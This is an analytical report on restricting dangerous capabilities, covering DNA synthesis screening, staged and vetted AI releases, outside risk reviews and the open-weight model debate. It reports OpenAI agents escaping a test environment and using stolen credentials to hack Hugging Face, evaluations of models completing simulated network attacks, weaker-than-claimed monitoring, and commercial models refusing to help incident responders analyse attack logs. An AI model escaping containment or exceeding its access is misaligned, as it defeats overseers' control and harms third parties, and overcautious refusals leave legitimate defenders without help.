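| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any more | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation |
| How it could change | A later president could revise it | Congress would have to amend the law, though Commerce would update the rules at least every two years |

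Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA from three people involved in earlier disputes. Drew Endy, who helped organise the 2025 Asilomar meeting, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do all its work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy, which binds only federally funded researchers, and hoped it would push companies to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall noted that it applies only in the United States. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

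Many of the companies that mandatory DNA synthesis screening would bind are asking for it, which is unusual for a limit on technology. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents the letter, which the think tank helped to organise. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to sign, because a firm that pays for screening voluntarily has to compete with firms that don't, and a law would put the same cost on all of them. Screening also appeals to the AI companies because it places most of the burden on another industry.

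These motives don't make the limit a bad one, and they help explain why it has progressed further than the data levels. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also credits bipartisan support in the United States, but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its own rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

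That depends on how much of the American market the rules cover. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening under the November policy, which won't be fully in force until October 2027. The Senate bill and a similar House bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and get a single law passed early in the next Congress.

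## AI models released in stages or only to selected users

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to hold back a powerful AI model they built, because the new rules on DNA synthesis don't apply to AI models. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that writes text, in 2019, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

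### GPT-2 comes out in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so the company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

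In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched from this refusal to releasing larger and larger versions in stages. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Selected research institutions could study the full model in the meantime. In an August update, OpenAI said that misuse of the half-size model or a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model.

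By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but the company hadn't found anyone doing so. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their cause. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the half-size model, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full one seemed to add little danger.

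OpenAI could not see every use of the model, and a competent disinformation campaign would have tried to stay hidden. Still, the staged approach gave the company some evidence from real use before the final release, which it could not have undone.

By the time OpenAI finished its staged release, an equivalent model had been public for 11 weeks. On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same.

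Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had announced in June that he would release a copy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, though his model also turned out to be weaker than he had thought. His decision did not stop the students at Brown from releasing theirs, a small example of the unilateralist's curse.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping ordinary research, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Other groups were working on similar models, and the warning brought OpenAI far more press attention than the research alone would have. The charge of hype is hard to settle, because a sincere warning and a publicity stunt would have looked similar in February 2019. But OpenAI did make its results harder to reproduce, because many university groups couldn't afford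 to rebuild GPT-2 to check them, though a wealthy laboratory could.

OpenAI chose which partners could examine the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford University, recommends that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Outside auditors might otherwise keep quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing access to the next one.

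OpenAI defended the staged release of GPT-2 mainly as practice. In August 2019 it argued that the problems with large models would grow, and that its experience would help the field decide how to publish stronger ones. GPT-2 was a good model to practise on because a mistake in either direction would do limited harm. If the fears were exaggerated, researchers lost nine months of full access to one text generator.

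Other developers did not generally adopt the practice. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, so that researchers could learn to detect it. At first the team emailed the largest version to researchers who asked, but it published the weights a few months later. Salesforce published a comparable model at once. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later said that they were dangerous, and that this was a reason to publish them, so that researchers could prepare defences.

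Staged release also works only if nothing leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, but serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

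Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security, where "responsible disclosure" means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan complained that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the month or so common in that field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison with computer security holds, and when publishing a discovery prevents more misuse than it causes.

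How much a release helps attackers depends on how likely they were to get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. What a developer releases changes who falls into that zone. A research insight mainly helps experts, while a model's weights mainly help people who couldn't afford to train one. A government propaganda office could probably have built its own GPT-2 in 2019, but an ordinary spammer couldn't.

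Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. They also ask how many extra people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. The answers vary greatly between fields.

| What someone might publish | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users over the internet |
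| How to copy a building's master key from an ordinary one | Replace the locks by hand, in every building that uses such keys |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a treatment or vaccine if one is possible; HIV still has no vaccine |
| How to enrich uranium | Very little, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |
| A model that imitates human voices | Persuade people to stop trusting voices, or scan their calls |

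A software maker can correct a flaw once and copy the correction to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for a weakness in the human immune system.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often among the harder kinds to defend against because AI imitates people. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. That fraud exploits the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects AI output helps less than it seems, since attackers can train their models to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, so publishing a paper could increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

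They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is the right question for a profession writing a rule, but it is less helpful to a single laboratory whose rivals have no such rule, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

### The restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, delaying release works best against this kind of danger, because defenders can use the same model to find and patch flaws first.

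Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through *Project Glasswing*. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it would share what it learned with the industry. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

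Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone patches it, so repairs are a better measure of what defenders achieved. Mozilla reported the same month that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. This is strong evidence that early access can help, at least where a well-organised team can fix flaws quickly. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who could struggle to handle so many reports at once.

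The restriction became a permanent system with two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos, which has fewer of these limits. By default, Anthropic keeps their usage records for 30 days to monitor safety. According to the unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September 2026, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

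The public therefore waited months for most of the model's abilities, and the most dangerous ones are still restricted. That is sensible for biology, where no patch will make the knowledge harmless. In cybersecurity, the case for restriction should weaken as defenders fix old flaws, although programmers keep writing new ones. How long a head start defenders need depends on how quickly they work and how soon others can offer the same ability, including as a model anyone can download.

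Selective access can fail in other ways. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on a news aggregator, lists a report that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. If the report is right, Anthropic could still shut them out, which Stability AI couldn't do once people had copied its weights. Vetting also lets a private company decide whose computers become safer first. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, so a hospital or water supplier elsewhere would probably benefit early only if its software came from one of them.

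### What happens when rivals catch up

Anthropic withheld its model from general release, but this was not a collective restriction. The dozens of organisations that took part in Project Glasswing agreed to terms for using Anthropic's model. Google and Microsoft joined the project, but this did not limit the models they build themselves.

OpenAI has a similar system. It began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, and in April it offered vetted defenders a less restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. In Anthropic's published comparisons, a later version, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each company used its own set of tasks, so the figures don't show exactly how far apart the models are.

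Two leading developers had therefore adopted roughly the same practice without a binding agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for this kind of result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his argument for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the others. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the decisions that cost Anthropic money. He adds that the approach works much better if the responsible company has some of the most capable models.

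That condition also weakens the argument, because a company that has to stay at the frontier can't slow down much when its rivals don't. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz summarises, points out that Anthropic has dropped its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may well be true, but the change supports the claim that one actor can't maintain a limit for long when it puts that actor at a disadvantage. The restriction on Mythos was easier to maintain because Anthropic could still sell the model to vetted customers and sell Fable to everyone else.

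The US government also intervened. According to Anthropic, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and the company then restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. This was closer to an imposed limit than anything the companies had done, but it also cut off defenders. People in other countries use the same software with the same flaws, so a rule that favours American defenders leaves foreign users less well protected.

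Restricting who can use a model also doesn't control what a company's own systems do before release. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used login details they had stolen to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task. No customer was involved, so vetting customers could not have prevented the incident.

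### Checking claims about models that outsiders can't use

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model that it wasn't selling. Merton's organised skepticism also requires that other people be able to test the claims. Some could, including Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which tried Mythos Preview on a simulated company network and found that it completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. This made it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warning as pure publicity, as critics had dismissed the warning about GPT-2.

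Claims about safety are harder to check than claims about ability, because the evidence includes a company's internal monitoring and its models' behaviour at work. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. The report deals partly with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to low, from very low in February.

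METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

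The public version left out some of the evidence behind this judgement, including examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the examples, since details of how a system evades monitoring could help someone else evade it. But removing them also hid evidence against the company's own safeguards, so anyone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

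In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems automating AI research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. So a company can also make its case look weaker than it is by leaving out evidence. Whether the omissions weaken or strengthen the case, outsiders can't judge the conclusion properly.

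The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's October review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But if Anthropic had blocked publication, the public would probably never have learned that a critical review existed.

Later agreements are better. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and could redact only non-public information. METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.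 The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a further step that Anthropic announced in October. Six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even embedded evaluators can't provide an adequate check. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff from reviewing Anthropic.

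The social ties are a less serious problem than METR's lack of authority. Scientists who review each other's papers often know each other too, and METR's criticisms in October don't seem to have been softened by friendship. But while METR can publish its disagreement, it can't delay a model or insist on seeing a document. A journal's reviewers can at least recommend rejecting a paper, and its authors can't dismiss them.

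In a pilot project in early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states where redacted information was important to its conclusions, and the public version did not need the companies' approval. The project is closer to a common standard than an invitation from one company, though the four companies took part voluntarily.

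Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Next Web found in Anthropic's August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026, leaving about 133 million chats unfiltered. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but for most of a year the public could not have known that a safeguard it had heard about was partly switched off.

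### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who will talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

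The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. According to ABC News, the researchers also warned in the letter that how the company had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

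OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company. The details of a break-in could help other attackers, and companies will give evaluators less access if they can't trust them to respect its limits. But OpenAI is judging a dispute about its own oversight, and it hasn't published enough for anyone else to tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or misjudged an unclear one.

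According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the underlying question is how staff may work with outside evaluators. The company and the evaluator could settle this in a written agreement that lists what employees may share and protects those who keep to the list. Without one, employees have to guess how much they may tell an evaluator, and the dismissals give them a reason to say less.

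## Open-weight AI models: whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. This problem led to a political dispute in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Kimi K3 matched the best American models in several areas.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,800 times as many as GPT-2. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, though some companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Running the model is much harder than downloading it, as Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised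 chips.

American companies were already switching to Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and nearly as good as the closed American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that in 2025 officials had considered several ways to discourage or block these models. One draft order would have let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but Kimi K3 revived the idea. The options officials discussed included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

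As part of the government's complaint, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. If he is right, the distillation would be just as objectionable had Moonshot kept Kimi K3's weights private.

On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against curbs on open-weight models. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the text. The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argued that prohibition was the wrong response. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.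 Google and OpenAI signed within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only developer of leading models that declined to sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published its weights. He wrote in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

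He also said the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to have to pass safety tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment before release. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, and hoped China might agree because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten it too.

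Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but rejected its claim that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, where defences take years to build.

### Who would profit from limits

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) calls this worry regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody can download, so a free model of similar quality directly threatens their revenue.

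Amodei answered that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

Amodei's statement is a good answer to the claim that he wants a ban, but a weaker answer to the charge of self-interest. Chinese developers with fewer chips and no distillation would compete less well with Anthropic, and a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory tests more easily than a small one. Accounts of what happened in private also differ. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open models. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions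 on Chinese rivals. Amodei denied only that Anthropic had sought a ban on open-weight models, so his statement could be accurate even if the company lobbied for narrower limits on Chinese firms.

Supporters of open models have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips that people need to run the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

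*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) explains why a developer's own preference is a poor guide to whether model weights should be released or withheld. A closed company keeps its subscription income whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights can win users and set a technical standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A developer's stake in the outcome is therefore a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

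### What publication gives up and what it provides

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor or ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude that current governance isn't equipped for these risks, but also reject a simple choice between open and closed.

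The House report gives a recent example of misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The case shows that criminals use such models, though it's unclear how much this one helped, since a capable attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

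The benefits of open weights are more ordinary and reach many more people. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a narrow task, and the developer can't change or withdraw the copy they depend on. Competition from free models also keeps prices down.

Open weights give researchers something closer to what Merton meant by organised skepticism. METR could study the risks of Anthropic's models only on terms that Anthropic accepted, but anyone with enough computing power can test Kimi K3 and publish the result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". AISI also needs open weights for some of its safety work. Weights alone allow only partial scrutiny, though, because they don't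 reveal the training data.

The most disputed benefit is defence. The best evidence for it comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. According to Commey, the company's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as an attempt to do harm. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Running the model locally also kept the evidence, including details of stolen credentials, away from outside providers.

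So safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a victim during an emergency. But there are remedies other than publishing weights to everyone. Commey suggests that providers could set up an emergency mode for responders whose identity they have confirmed, or that critical organisations could keep a vetted, non-public model on their own machines. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial services and having a self-hosted model as a fallback.

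### Marginal risk and a lag of four to seven months

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that such claims should be weighed by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and information. To estimate it, a researcher describes a specific threat, finds out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and looks for evidence of what the open model adds. The researcher must also assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

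Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not compared the risk from open models with the risk from existing technology. Researchers might show that a model would give out dangerous biological information, for example, but not check whether a search engine would do the same. In the examples Kapoor and colleagues examined, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because tools for that already existed and defenders could use them too. The added harm from fake sexual images of real people was much clearer.

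The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones. It matched each leading open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. It used 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and a smaller number of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

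| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Main simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This range describes the best open model on each kind of test, and other open models can be further behind, as the last row shows. Open models were also much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

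Kimi K3 was too new for this comparison, but AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it separately. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it can break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gives it a way in.

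AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would soon match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered that ability too dangerous for general release.

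These results complicate the use of marginal risk, which compares a new model with what people can already do. That baseline includes the last open model, so each release may add only a little to the one before while a year of releases adds a great deal. A reviewer who approves every small step could end up approving a total change they would have refused in one step. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what a whole field should do is a better guide here than a comparison with last month's model.

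Marginal risk also depends on whose existing tools we count. Zhipu's September model added little for a bank that already had Mythos Preview, but it added a lot for a criminal who could never have passed Anthropic's checks. A single figure for the marginal risk of a release would hide that difference. The lag measures only cyber ability, so we can't use it to predict how soon open models will match closed ones in biology, the area that worries Amodei most.

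### Who would otherwise go without

Commey builds a mathematical model around that difference, with three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminals, can go to some trouble to get what they want. Opportunists would misuse an AI model mainly if it were easy to get. Defenders include the many volunteers and small organisations that maintain software.

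If a company withholds its model, members of each group may still find a substitute. They could build one, steal the weights, distil a commercial service, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights immediately would give everyone the capability at once. Compared with withholding, release therefore adds

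ΔC = *q* × e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the capability is to that group. A high λ means that the group would probably have got hold of something similar anyway, so release adds little.

In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and take just over a year on average to find a substitute. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and take about 17 months. Opportunists have no realistic substitute, so their rate is close to zero. If the capability is equally useful to everyone, release adds these shares of it:

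| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

Withholding therefore hurts defenders more than it hurts the adversaries it is meant to stop. This is true whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders were faster, withholding would hurt adversaries more. For example, if the rate of finding substitutes were 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release would help adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders after a year.

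The defenders' advantage is also fragile. With the rates in the main example, it disappears at one year if the capability is about 28% more useful for attack than for defence. That margin is small in cybersecurity, where finding one weak point is often easier than fixing them all, and it would be tiny in biology.

Opportunists matter even more. Suppose that defenders prevent as much harm with a given capability as sophisticated adversaries cause. After a year, release has given defenders only 11 percentage points more than adversaries, but it has given opportunists nearly everything. If opportunists cause even a ninth as much harm, they cancel the defenders' advantage. Supporters of openness would then need to justify release by other benefits, such as privacy and competition. The argument that bad actors will get the technology anyway is therefore strongest for states with their own AI laboratories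 and weakest for opportunists, such as an aggrieved teenager.

Nobody has measured any of these rates. Commey chose them for illustration and lists them among the quantities that a serious release decision would need. AISI's lag can't be used to derive them, because a model's release date isn't the date on which a particular group can use it. A small defender or a petty criminal, for example, may not have 64 specialised chips.

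The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which doesn't fit the events of 2026 well. The most likely substitute for a withheld American model is one that a Chinese company releases to everyone. Opportunists then get it on the same day as everyone else, so the "nearly 100%" in the table holds only until that day. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a single company can keep a new hacking ability from casual attackers for about that long. Withholding the model will probably delay a hostile intelligence service for less time, since the service can also try to steal the weights.

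This is also where one company's withholding differs most from a collective restriction. If every developer capable of building such a model agreed to wait, opportunists would have nothing to download and the delay could last much longer. Commey's calculation takes the rates as given, but an agreement would lower them, though least for states that could build the model in secret.

### Four ways to release a model

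Commey compares four policies. A developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with hardly any. Commey ranks the policies by adding up the benefits of wide use, then subtracting the harm from attacks and casual misuse and a one-time penalty for irreversibility.

The irreversibility term covers losses that occur because nobody can recall released weights, such as harm from a dangerous use discovered years later. It is separate from everyday misuse so that the same harm isn't counted twice. In the main example, the term is 0.38 for weights with safeguards, 0.52 for weights without them and zero for controlled access. These units have no meaning outside the model. Controlled access can also lead to rare disasters, for instance if a thief breaks into the provider or a government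 takes it over. Commey varies the loss from these as well.

It may be reasonable to put a number on irreversibility in cybersecurity. Doing so is much harder for the catastrophes that worry Bostrom, because a small chance of an enormous loss could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The model takes the size of the loss from a catastrophe as an input, so people can't use it to resolve a disagreement about how large that loss would be.

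Early access for defenders, as in the selected-user releases of 2026, helps only if they put protection in place in time. They have to finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In the main example μ is 2.5 a year, which means that defenders need about five months on average. A window of one year then succeeds 70% of the time, and a window of five months 55% of the time. But if defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and extending it forever would hardly improve that. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the length of a window to results, such as tested patches and the share of important software they cover,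 instead of picking a date.

Removable safeguards on published weights can be worth including even though a skilled attacker will remove them, because a casual user may not bother. They also cause trouble for legitimate users, as Hugging Face found with the commercial models.

Commey ran the comparison on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them.

| Policy | Best in | What favours it |
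|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Casual misuse would be severe, and adversaries are slow to find substitutes |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | Casual misuse would be fairly high, but wide defensive use is valuable enough to justify publishing eventually |
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Casual misuse would be moderate, and many independent defenders make everyone safer |
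| Open weights with few safeguards | 6.8% | Casual misuse would be very low, so safeguards mainly hinder legitimate users |

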